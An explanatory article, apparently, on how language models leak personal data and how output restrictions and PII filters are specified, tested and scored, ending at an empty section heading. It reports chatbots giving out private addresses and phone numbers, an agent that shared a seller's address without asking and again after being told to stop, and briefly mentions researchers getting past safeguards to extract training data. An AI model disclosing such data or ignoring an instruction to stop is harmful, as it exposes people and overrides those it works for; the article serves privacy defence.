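# Technical restrictions that stop a language model from outputting personal data, and how to verify them

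## Where personal data in a model's answers comes from

Companies that sell services built on large language models often tell customers that the service will not reveal personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, such as a home address or mobile number. This is an output restriction, a rule that certain content must not appear in the system's output. A leak is any output that breaks the rule. Developers can enforce the rule by changing what the model learns, what it receives, how the software picks each word, or what happens to the text before it reaches the user. Which of these helps depends on how the personal data got into the answer.

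### How a model writes a phone number

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, call language models "complex probability-calculating machines" and stress that they have no built-in way to check whether text is correct. The model contains no table where it could look up a phone number.

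The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a string s with tokens s₁ to sᵣ, following a prompt p:

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sᵣ | p, s₁ … sᵣ₋₁)

Suppose a phone number splits into four tokens, and training has raised their probabilities to 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. Multiplying these shows that the model will write that exact number in about 62% of attempts. Ten digits chosen at random would match it once in ten billion attempts on average.

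Whether personal data appears in an answer also depends on how tokens are picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text. Most chat services instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so repeating a prompt can produce less likely strings. A number with a 5% chance of appearing in one answer has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32 answers (1 − 0.95³²).

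A model is a file of weights, the numbers set by training. Customers rarely use it alone. They use a system that adds the vendor's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, web search results, connections to other software, and perhaps filters and logs. The context is everything the system passes to the model for one answer. Ji and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 ran inside ChatGPT and was also available to outside developers for their own products. Two products can therefore use the same weights and still give out completely different personal data.

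### Three sources for one number

Take an invented private person, Dana Whitlock of Washington, whose mobile number is 202-555-0143.

Personal data in a model's answer may come from text the model has memorised, meaning specific pieces of its training data that it can reproduce. For example, a club newsletter might list its membership secretary's phone number, and forty websites might copy the page. If those copies are in the training data, someone who types the opening of the newsletter could get the rest from the model, including the phone number. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), measured memorisation is higher for rare or unique sequences, duplicated examples, larger models and longer prompts.

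The number may instead come from the context, even if the model's weights contain nothing about Whitlock. For example, a user asks for her number, the system runs a web search that finds a people-search site, and the model copies the number from the page into its answer. The number could also come from an uploaded spreadsheet or a customer record.

The model may also make the number up. Suppose a user asks for the phone number of a small plumbing firm in Washington. The model retained nothing usable about it from training, but a phone number is the likely continuation, so the model writes 202 and seven more plausible digits, which happen to form Whitlock's number. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something shaped like an address, whether or not the address exists. The same paper shows that a model's output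 can mix invented and recalled addresses. Given 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, the open model GPT-J-6B wrote, on average over three runs, 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron company emails in its training data. Only a comparison with that data could distinguish them from the invented ones.

Personal data in a model's answers can come from its training text, from web search, or from the model making up details that happen to match a real person's. Deleting a newsletter that contains someone's phone number from the training text doesn't stop the model from finding the number on a people-search site. Turning off web search doesn't remove what the model memorized in training. Even if a vendor did both, the model could still invent a plausible phone number that may belong to a real person. A detector, a program that flags apparent personal data in finished text,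 can check output from all three sources, but it can't tell from the digits alone whether a number belongs to a shop or a private person.

### How much models memorise

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measures memorised personal data in Pythia, a family of openly released models of different sizes. Researchers choose Pythia mainly because its training text, a public collection named the Pile, is available for inspection. The team ran pattern-matching detectors over the Pile, checked a sample of the hits by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, IP addresses (which identify machines on the internet) and North American phone numbers. For each item, they prompted the model with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded it and generated a continuation by greedy decoding. An item counted as memorised only if the model reproduced it exactly.

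The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model returned about 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The phone number percentages correspond to about six numbers in all, which is too few to show much about how the reproduction rate for phone numbers changes with model size.

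Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, studied a similar question in the same models, using 500 Pile documents that each contained an email address or a phone number. The study drew 32 random samples per document instead of one greedy continuation. Maricato also repeated every query with an unrelated prompt and excluded any identifier that appeared there too, since a very common address might come up anywhere. The 6.9-billion-parameter model leaked the identifier for 16.6% of the documents (21.3% of those with an email address and 9.5% of those with a phone number). Leakage was about three times as high where the preceding text was code or markup as where it was prose. The phone number rate is higher than the one found with greedy continuations, as expected with 32 tries, though the two samples of documents also differ.

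Personal data that a model seems to have memorized may instead come from cues in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual models in 32 languages. It measured how much of each target, such as an email address or phone number, was already in the prompt, by dividing the length of the longest string the two shared by the length of the target. The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained on average 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number by this measure. Often a fax number that differed by one or two digits came just before the phone number. With such cues excluded, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

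Given this objection, the Pythia figures probably overstate memorisation somewhat. Subramani and colleagues did not control for cues, and a prompt that contains a person's name and employer gives away much of a typical work email address. Maricato's unrelated prompts cannot separate memorisation from guessing either, because changing the prompt removes the cues along with the context. But the two bodies of work used different models and training text, and the Pile contains a good deal of code, where copies are common and where Maricato found the most leakage. The evidence suggests that models of this size memorise some personal data, that email addresses are the most exposed, and that some of the apparent recall is guesswork. A correct guess still discloses the person's address, and deleting the address from the training data will not stop a model from deriving it from a name.

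These percentages do not apply to current commercial models. Pythia models are small by present standards and were not trained to refuse requests. Commercial developers may also have removed personal data from their training text, though outsiders mostly cannot check. The test assumes someone who already has the exact text that precedes the identifier, so the share of ordinary answers that contain personal data is nowhere near 13.6%. The larger size of commercial models would probably raise the rate, since both studies found more leakage in larger models. Memorised text can be extracted from commercial models too. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers got around the safeguards of deployed proprietary systems and extracted memorised training samples at scale. Nobody outside the vendors can measure the rate for a current product, which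 is why Maricato leaves closed commercial models to future work.

### What happened in deployed products

Most incidents reported in the press began with an ordinary question rather than a deliberate attempt to extract personal data. When anyone could trace the source of the data, it was usually the model's context.

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by entering the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts were just a name and the word "address", according to Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Ten answers gave the person's current home address at once, seven gave an outdated home address, and four gave a correct work address. In a dozen cases Grok returned someone else's details, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright once. The OECD's *Grok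 AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, classes the disclosures as harm that had already occurred.

*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes that Futurism's screenshots show the system crediting at least some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. This suggests that the system took those addresses from pages it fetched while answering. If so, removing personal data from the training set would have made little difference.

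A second round of reports followed in May 2026, when Eileen Guo wrote in MIT Technology Review about chatbots that give out real phone numbers. Her article covered ongoing work by Yael Eiger and two collaborators, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). The article prompted the journalist Matt Novak to ask several chatbots for his own number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a former address and a number he had used for many years. Both were in a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016, which ChatGPT seems to have found by searching. When asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave the number of a different Matt Novak.

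A model can leak personal data from its context without running a search. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, a blog post from October 2026, describes a seller who let Meta's Muse agent handle messages about a used keyboard and gave it his address as the pickup point. Muse accepted an offer and sent the buyer the address without asking the seller. The seller says he then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but it sent the address out again.

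Other cases remain unexplained. Novak retells one from Guo's article: a software developer in Israel began to get customer-service calls because Gemini, Google's chatbot, was giving out his number. Pérez Colomé (2026) reports a similar case from Spain in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono…*. Between August and October 2026, an engineer named Fernando received at least eight calls or messages from people who wanted a pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a car wash or a delivery of mangoes. When he could find out where they had got his number, the source was usually Gemini Flash, and once ChatGPT.

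The experts who looked at Fernando's case disagree about the source of the number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) summarises their views. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on business pages in the training data; Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that a company held it before him. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests the models invented it, since they do not produce digits evenly and may favour certain sequences. Google also spoke of a possible hallucination, the usual term for invented content. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is some evidence against a live lookup but does not help decide between training data and invention. Two companies' products gave the same number, which seems to favour a shared source over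 invention, but a single ChatGPT case is weak evidence.

### Three kinds of claim

Vendors respond to such concerns with claims that sound alike but mean very different things. "The model is trained to refuse" is about the model's weights. "A filter catches it" is about the system, where a detector inspects text and triggers an action such as masking or blocking. "It cannot happen" is a guarantee that must hold for every input under listed assumptions.

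Refusal training usually works through human feedback. As Ji and colleagues explain, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a score, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If raters prefer "I can't share private contact details" to an address, the refusal becomes more probable and the address less so. The arithmetic of the final step explains why the address never disappears. The model gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, positive or negative, and converts the scores into probabilities:

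pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model turns scores into token probabilities with an exponential, which is always greater than zero, so every token, and therefore every string of tokens, has some probability. Training changes the scores and can make a leak very rare, which is useful, but one leak per 100,000 requests is still about 100 leaks in ten million requests. Many services also discard the least likely tokens at each step. This removes whatever is improbable at that point, whether or not it is personal, and a differently worded prompt can make the same data probable again.

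The chatbots' responses are consistent with this. ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined Futurism's simple requests for addresses in December 2025. A month later, these three and Meta AI refused Sherman's requests, although Gemini named websites that list people's addresses when asked a second question. By May 2026, ChatGPT was giving Novak his old address, while Grok refused him even when he said it was an emergency. An outsider cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's weights or a filter, or whether the vendor changed either between tests.

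A developer's claim to filter harmful requests may not cover requests for personal data. Dupré quotes xAI as promising, in the model card that describes Grok, "model-based filters" against classes of harmful requests. xAI did not specifically list requests for personal information among those classes, so the filters could work as described without blocking requests for home addresses. Even a filter aimed at such requests will miss some, so a claim about it is a claim about how often it detects them.

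Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced controls could not guarantee that a model would never produce an undesirable output. This is still true of refusal training and of broad categories such as "harmful" text. Narrower guarantees can be proved. Differential privacy, for instance, sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of training data can change the probability of any output. A vendor that makes the third claim has to state which source of personal data its proof covers, because a proof about training data would not cover Novak's address, which ChatGPT read in a PDF.

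## Stating the restriction so that it can be checked

A vendor's statement that its assistant "never outputs personal data" is too vague to test. If an answer contains "Maria Jensen, 14 March", a tester can't decide whether it breaks the rule without knowing whether Maria Jensen exists, whether the date is her birthday or a delivery date, who is reading the answer, and what that reader already knows. Two careful testers could reasonably disagree. "Outputs" is also unclear, because a system sends text to logs and other software as well as to the screen.

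Marketing for privacy tools often fails to say what setting a tool is meant for. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) examined 11 public tools that protect what people type into chatbots. All 11 were presented as protection for general chatbot use, and none was built for a particular setting. The paper quotes slogans such as "Secure your AI. Everywhere it matters". These tools act on text going into a model, but a promise about text coming out has the same defect if it names no setting.

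### What a program can decide

Some restrictions forbid a set of strings that a program can recognise. Payment card numbers are the usual example, because the last digit is a checksum, calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, while 1234 5678 9012 3456 gives 64 and fails. A program can therefore check whether any given text breaks a rule against 16-digit strings that pass the checksum.

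That rule still doesn't quite match what a customer means by "card number". One in ten random 16-digit strings passes the checksum, so the rule will catch some order numbers. Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed labelling instructions for 12 kinds of identifier at Cisco (*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, 2026). Under their instructions, 4111 1111 1111 1111 does not count as a card number if the text identifies it as an order number. A number that the text presents as a card number counts even if it fails the checksum, and so do the last four digits alone. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning, but a person or a model has to read the surrounding sentence to apply it.

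Recognizing names always requires reading the surrounding text. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that pattern matching finds nearly all email addresses and card numbers but almost no personal names. Most restrictions are meant to protect private people, so the check must also establish whether a name belongs to one. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) contrasts a sentence naming Satya Nadella as Microsoft's chief executive with one that gives a private woman's name and home address. The words that identify something as personal data can also be far from it in the text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's free detector on conversations where a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The detector missed more of these numbers as the gap grew.

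The hardest category is details that identify someone only in combination. "The island's midwife had a kidney transplant in June" contains no name or number, but if the island has one midwife, her neighbours know who she is. A program would need the same local knowledge to catch this. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers inferred sensitive information from the clues left after names and numbers were removed. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) measures the problem by scoring each of 675 documents on what a model can infer about each person in it. The score depends on how well that model guesses, so a restriction that relies on the score has to name the model and specify what it could look up.

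### Experts label the same text differently

Vendors often support a claim with a score on a benchmark, a collection of texts in which someone has marked the personal data. The score depends on what that person chose to mark. *PIIBench* (2026) combines ten public collections, which it describes as having "mutually incompatible annotation schemes", and maps more than 80 label names to 48 types. After this mapping, the same label can still cover different kinds of strings in different collections.

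To measure how much this matters, Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel a benchmark from AI4Privacy according to their written instructions. In five categories (card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers), 59–86% of the examples labelled positive in either set were positive only in the original set. In one such example, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", the number was originally labelled as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that were positive in both sets and in 0.24% of those that were positive only in the original set.

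A detector's score can depend heavily on the labels used to test it. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of social security numbers according to the new labels and 24% according to the original ones, although its output was the same in both cases.

It is unclear which labels are right. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed examples and agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases, so considerable disagreement remains even among models that may share the same habits. AI4Privacy's texts are synthetic, so the original labels probably show what each string was meant to be, while the new ones show what a reader can tell from the text. The original labels may be the better guide for an output restriction, because a real passport number is a leak whether or not the word "passport" appears next to it.

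Benchmarks also differ on whose data counts. SPY, a set of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations, counts only data about the author of the text. If a patient mentions her sister's phone number, SPY does not count it. De Bourcy and colleagues found that only 41% of what OpenAI's detector marked as personal data in SPY matched the benchmark's labels. After further training on a tenth of SPY's training texts, 96% did. Much of the gap probably came from the difference in definition, which the detector could learn from a few examples.

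### Whether the flow suits the setting

A rule about phone numbers applies equally to the business number a plumber wants strangers to have and the number a patient gave a clinic so that the clinic could call him.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference by defining privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared. When an assistant gives a customer the plumber's number, the condition is that she published it for this purpose. When a clinic's assistant gives a nurse the patient's number, the condition is that the nurse needs it to care for the patient. If the assistant gives the same number to another patient, the flow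 is inappropriate, even though only the recipient and the condition have changed.

Detectors handle this contrast only in part. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags business numbers on purpose and leaves the decision to the application. OpenAI's detector is meant to skip them, because its label covers only numbers associated with a private person. Neither detector can tell whether the reader is the nurse or the other patient, since the sentence is identical in both cases, so the system has to supply the reader's role.

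A tester needs a verdict, so a testable restriction has to turn the theory's norms into a fixed list of who may receive what. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would object to such a checklist, and their objection is sound as a reading of the theory. In their view, eight of the nine language-model studies they reviewed replaced appropriate flow with something narrower, such as secrecy or compliance with a statute. Legality is a poor substitute because photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be lawful and still violate their privacy. The checklist is much easier to write for a single setting, such as a clinic's booking assistant with perhaps three kinds of reader, than for a general chatbot with every kind. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate deployments for separate uses partly for this reason.

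### Invented facts about real people

Whoever writes the restriction also has to specify whether it covers false statements. In March 2025 the Vienna privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen (noyb, 2025). When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons. In the complaint, noyb relies on the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

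According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI responded to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth by saying that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. The Holmen case is still pending, and noyb lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority. Lawyers have not settled whether a hallucinated statement about a person is personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, argues that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

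Testers cannot detect an invented crime by searching for a format or matching it to a record. A vendor could comply with the rule "no output contains data from our customer files" and still produce the Holmen answer. That rule also would not cover an invented phone number that happens to belong to someone, but a rule against anything in the format of a phone number would. To cover invented facts, a vendor could forbid any statement about a named private person unless it comes from a document that the answer cites. Testers can check that rule without knowing whether the statement is true.

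### Where text leaves the system

Many current models write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the answer. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a user asked an open model for a company announcement that omitted the employee's name, staff number and email address. The announcement left them out, but the trace repeated all three. Users may never see the trace, but Das and colleagues point out that companies often log it or display it in developers' tools.

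Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, measured such leaks in six models. They put 11 types of personal data into prompts, set a policy against repeating it, and then asked for it. The data came back in 52.3% of tests when they asked directly and in 86.3% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second prompt was written to extract the data and also required a fixed output format, so reasoning may not explain the whole increase. Their definition of a leak is easy to check because a program only has to find the exact string from the prompt in the trace or the answer, ignoring differences in formatting. Paraphrases do not count.

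Systems of several agents, meaning models that each carry out part of a task, have more output channels. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, distinguish seven: final answers, messages between agents, requests to outside tools, the tools' replies, shared memory, logs, and files. Each test scenario has a set V of private fields and, for each channel j, a set Aⱼ of fields that the task allows there. A leak occurs if

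sim(v, text in channel j) > τ for some field v in V but not in Aⱼ

where sim measures how closely the text matches the field, and the threshold τ determines how loose a paraphrase still counts. Over 4,979 runs, the final answer leaked in 27.2% and the agents' messages in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs the answer was clean but an internal channel leaked. The models date from 2024, and the definition is strict, since it counts an unnecessary field passed between two parts of the same system. A company might reasonably tolerate that, provided its restriction says so.

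### What the statement has to fix

A tester can work with a restriction that settles the following points:

- The categories, each with a way to decide it: a checksum, a set of written labelling instructions, or a named model that judges.
- The exceptions, such as the company's own phone number, or a customer's own data when that customer has logged in.
- The languages and formats. De Bourcy and colleagues tested phone numbers spelled out in words and email addresses in the phonetic alphabet ("charlie oscar"), and they warn that performance may drop outside English. The statement has to say whether such forms count.
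- The output channels, including traces and logs.
- Who may try to break the restriction, and with what access. El Yagoubi and colleagues use three levels: nobody, someone who plants text in pages or documents that the system reads, and someone who controls one of its tools or works inside the company. Ahrend and colleagues add people who read stored logs later. The statement should also set the number of attempts.
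- The tolerated failure rate, with its unit: leaks per 100,000 answers, for example, or per attack. Categories can have different limits. Ahrend and colleagues weight a leaked card number nine times as heavily as a leaked name. False alarms need a limit as well, and Hsu and Berlin allow each category to flag at most 0.1% of conversations that do not contain it. A limit of zero leaks calls for a guarantee, because no finite number of tests can establish it.

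### One restriction written three ways

Suppose a dental clinic in Washington runs a booking assistant. The clinic could write its restriction as a slogan: "The assistant never reveals patients' personal data." It could write a pattern rule: "No message to a user contains ten digits in a row, ignoring spaces and punctuation, except the clinic's own number." Or it could list the permitted outputs: "Every message to a user is one of 60 approved sentences, in which only the date, the time and the branch name vary."

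| Message to a user | Slogan | Pattern rule | Permitted outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana Whitlock's number is 202-555-0143. | Depends on the reader | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Her number is two zero two, five five five, zero one four three. | Depends on the reader | Complies | Breaks it |
| Your booking reference is 4410 772 093. | Complies | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| The mayor's husband is coming in at ten. | Testers may disagree | Complies | Breaks it |
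| Your next appointment is on 3 March at 10:00. | Depends on the reader | Complies | Complies |

A program can apply both the pattern rule and the list, and it can enforce the list while the model writes. The list blocks the spelled-out number and the mayor's husband without anyone having to define personal data. But it also prevents the assistant from answering questions nobody anticipated, such as whether to take ibuprofen before an extraction.

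The appointment sentence can leak personal data even though it is on the list. If someone else types Whitlock's name and receives the sentence, that person learns that she is a patient and when she will be away from home. The clinic therefore needs to require that the assistant send an appointment sentence only to the patient whose appointment it is, after that patient has logged in.

If the clinic also wants free conversation, it could keep the list for appointments and write a longer rule for everything else: "A patient's phone number, in digits or in words, appears in at most one of every 100,000 English and Spanish conversations with users who have no staff login and may send up to 50 messages each. This limit covers both messages to users and stored logs." The clinic can check this against its own patient file. A buyer can see from reading the rule that it does not cover names, diagnoses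 or invented numbers.

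## Filters that scan the text before it is delivered

A vendor can run a filter that checks each message for personal data after the model writes it and before the user receives it. The vendor doesn't need access to the model's weights to do this. How often the filter misses personal data or flags harmless text depends on its settings and the kind of text.

### How a detector works

The simplest detector is a pattern, which describes the form a string must have. "Three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen, four digits" matches Dana Whitlock's number, 202-555-0143. For card numbers, the detector can then verify the checksum. If the format is ambiguous, it can look for context words nearby, such as "call" or "mobile". Hsu and Berlin, for example, count a row of digits as a bank account number only if the text mentions something like banking or payments.

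Names and street addresses have no fixed format, so detectors need trained models to find them. Ahrend and colleagues note that companies often combine patterns, name recognisers and classifiers. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a pipeline in which rules find phone, card and tax numbers while a small language model finds names and addresses. Presidio, a free toolkit that Microsoft first developed, also pairs patterns with a general-purpose name recogniser. Minko and colleagues consider it very precise on emails and phone numbers but weaker on names and free-form addresses.

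OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, uses a single trained model to detect all its categories of personal data. De Bourcy and colleagues built it from a small text-generating model. They replaced the layer that scores possible next tokens with one that scores labels, and let each token's label depend on the text before and after it. The filter labels a whole text in one pass and is small enough to run on a laptop.

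The model recognises eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark the first token of an item, a token inside it, its last token, or an item that is a single token. A label for background text brings the total to 33. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the model labels "Ben" as the beginning of a person and "Morgan" as the end, "lives" and "at" as background, and "12", "3rd" and "St." as the beginning, inside and end of an address.

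Each of the model's eight layers combines information from up to 128 tokens on either side of a token, so information can travel at most 1,024 tokens in either direction. A definition several pages earlier therefore cannot affect a label, even though the filter accepts texts of 128,000 tokens. This may partly explain why the filter missed more account numbers the further they were from the codeword's definition, though de Bourcy and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such examples in training.

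The filter then has to assemble the labels into whole items, called spans. Taking the most probable label for each token can produce nonsense, such as a name that begins and never ends. The filter therefore scores whole sequences of labels y₁ to y_T:

score(y₁ … y_T) = start(y₁) + Σₜ s(t, yₜ) + Σₜ b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + end(y_T)

Here s(t, y) is the model's score for label y at token t, and b is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next, with impossible moves ruled out. A standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the highest-scoring label sequence without trying every possible sequence.

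Suppose the text is just "Dana Whitlock". The model gives "Dana" a probability of 0.5 for beginning a name, 0.4 for being a complete name and 0.1 for background. It gives "Whitlock" 0.5 for background and 0.45 for ending a name. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a beginning followed by an end gets 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, while a complete name followed by background gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The first sequence is higher, so the filter marks both words. If the operator halves the weight of moving from a beginning to an end, that sequence falls to about 0.11. The second sequence is then higher, and "Whitlock" stays visible.

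Many other detectors give each candidate a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a candidate counts as personal data. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of real personal data that the detector finds. It also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, and usually lowers precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Privacy Filter's six adjustable settings for moves between labels serve the same purpose.

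Changing Privacy Filter's categories requires further training. The GLiNER family of detectors instead takes category names as input along with the text, so an operator can add a category by typing its name. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes one such model trained on 42 categories, which may overlap, so it can mark both a full name and the surname within it. Hsu and Berlin point out that popular versions reprocess the category definitions with every text, so more detailed definitions make them slower.

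### Masking, blocking and replacing

Amazon's cloud service lets customers block a whole message or mask the personal data with a tag that names its category, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025). Microsoft's Azure lets them either flag personal data in the model's output or block the entire output, with a separate setting for each category. With masking, a false alarm removes only a phrase rather than the whole answer, but the user still receives the rest of the message, including any personal data the detector missed.

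In the launch post for Privacy Filter, OpenAI shows a work email in which the filter replaces the names, email address and phone number with tags. The filter also masks the date of a product launch, although its date category is meant to cover only dates that identify a private person.

If the action depends on the category, the detector also has to get the category right. In an example from Hsu and Berlin, one GLiNER model labelled a card number in a German sentence as a tax number, and another labelled it as a phone number. With the second model, a service that blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers would have let the card number through.

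Some systems replace personal data with realistic substitutes so that the text still reads naturally. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) compared this with masking on 100 synthetic documents, such as payslips and bank statements, using Privacy Filter as the detector. With both methods, 24.9% of the true values remained in the text, because neither method changes values that the detector misses. A substitute phone number in a chatbot's answer might also belong to a real person.

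### Text that appears as the model writes it

Most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter therefore has to either check text before the sentence is complete or delay what the user sees.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. By default, the service collects a chunk of text, runs the filters on it and releases it only if it passes. In asynchronous mode, users see each token at once while the filters run in the background, and a warning arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A name, home address and phone number fit into 100 characters, so a user could read all three before the stream stops. Microsoft recommends that customers who choose this mode remove flagged text from the screen, but the user may already have copied it.

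Amazon offers the same choice. Its asynchronous mode does not support masking, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. LiteLLM is a popular gateway between applications and models. Its *Bedrock Guardrails* documentation describes a stricter default, which withholds the whole answer until it passes one scan. Customers can instead scan the text after it has streamed, which LiteLLM calls "detect-and-log, not prevention".

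Scanning in chunks can miss personal data that is split between two chunks. If one chunk ends with "202-555-" and the next begins with "0143", neither part looks like a complete phone number. The words that explain a number may also fall in a different chunk, which can make the number harder to detect. In De Bourcy and colleagues' tests on short sentences, Privacy Filter found 91.9% of phone numbers when an explanation such as "my home landline number" came first, 57.4% when it came afterwards, and 31.8% when there was none. A system can reduce the problem by rescanning some of the previous chunk and holding back the end of the current one. Neither Microsoft's nor Amazon's page explains how the service handles a number split between chunks, so a tester should check.

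### What the published scores count

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has 98.04% recall and 94.04% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark from AI4Privacy. The headline figure of 96% is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These figures count tokens. If a detector marks seven of an address's eight tokens and misses only the house number, token-level recall is 87.5%, but exact-span scoring, which requires the right beginning and end, counts the address as missed. When de Bourcy and colleagues scored the same run by exact spans, F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.926. They also had a language model review the filter's apparent false alarms, and it judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data that the benchmark had not labeled. Correcting for these raised token-level F1 to 0.974. They tried the same review on apparent misses but made no corrections because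 the reviewing model agreed with people only 85% of the time.

Independent researchers have since tested the filter. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran it on 32 benchmarks without training it further. Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026), in *ASIRF*, used it as a baseline for their own detector. Both evaluations included PII-Masking-300k and the legal and medical texts in SPY. Zaratiana and colleagues also tested the filter on SPY.

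| Test of Privacy Filter | Recall on PII-Masking-300k | Recall on SPY | What counts as found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Bourcy and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.795 | Each token |
| Priyadarshini and Ghanem | 0.800 | 0.863 | Tokens, with partial overlap allowed |
| Uppala | 0.849 | 0.818 medical, 0.814 legal | Exact boundaries |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Not tested | 0.671 medical, 0.640 legal | Exact boundaries and category |

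Uppala required exact boundaries on SPY, as did Zaratiana and colleagues, but their recall figures differ by about 15 points on medical text and 17 on legal text. Much of the gap is probably because Zaratiana and colleagues also required the correct category, while Uppala describes the main score only in terms of boundaries. SPY has separate categories for names and usernames, but Privacy Filter puts both under "private person". Zaratiana and colleagues translated each of the filter's categories into one of SPY's, so if "private person" became "name", every username counted as missed even when the filter had marked it perfectly. They also used 100 documents per subject, while Uppala used up to 2,000, so chance could account for a few points.

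Small differences in where a span starts or ends can also affect a filter's score. Sadani and Kumar noticed that Privacy Filter sometimes includes the space before a name in the span, which a strict comparison would count as an error. Hsu and Berlin remove such spaces before comparing. Minko and colleagues describe a more extreme case in a Russian benchmark that labels each address as a single span. Their models marked the city, street and flat separately and scored close to zero. After the pipeline merged the pieces, the best F1 for addresses was 0.687.

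An output restriction should be judged by whether a reader can still learn the protected fact. Requiring the filter to identify the right category is too strict, because a username mislabelled as a name is still hidden if the filter masks both categories. Token-level scoring can be too lenient, because the one token the filter misses may be the house number. The best measure would be the share of answers from which the filter removed everything the restriction forbids, but none of these benchmarks includes it.

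### Different subjects, languages and formats

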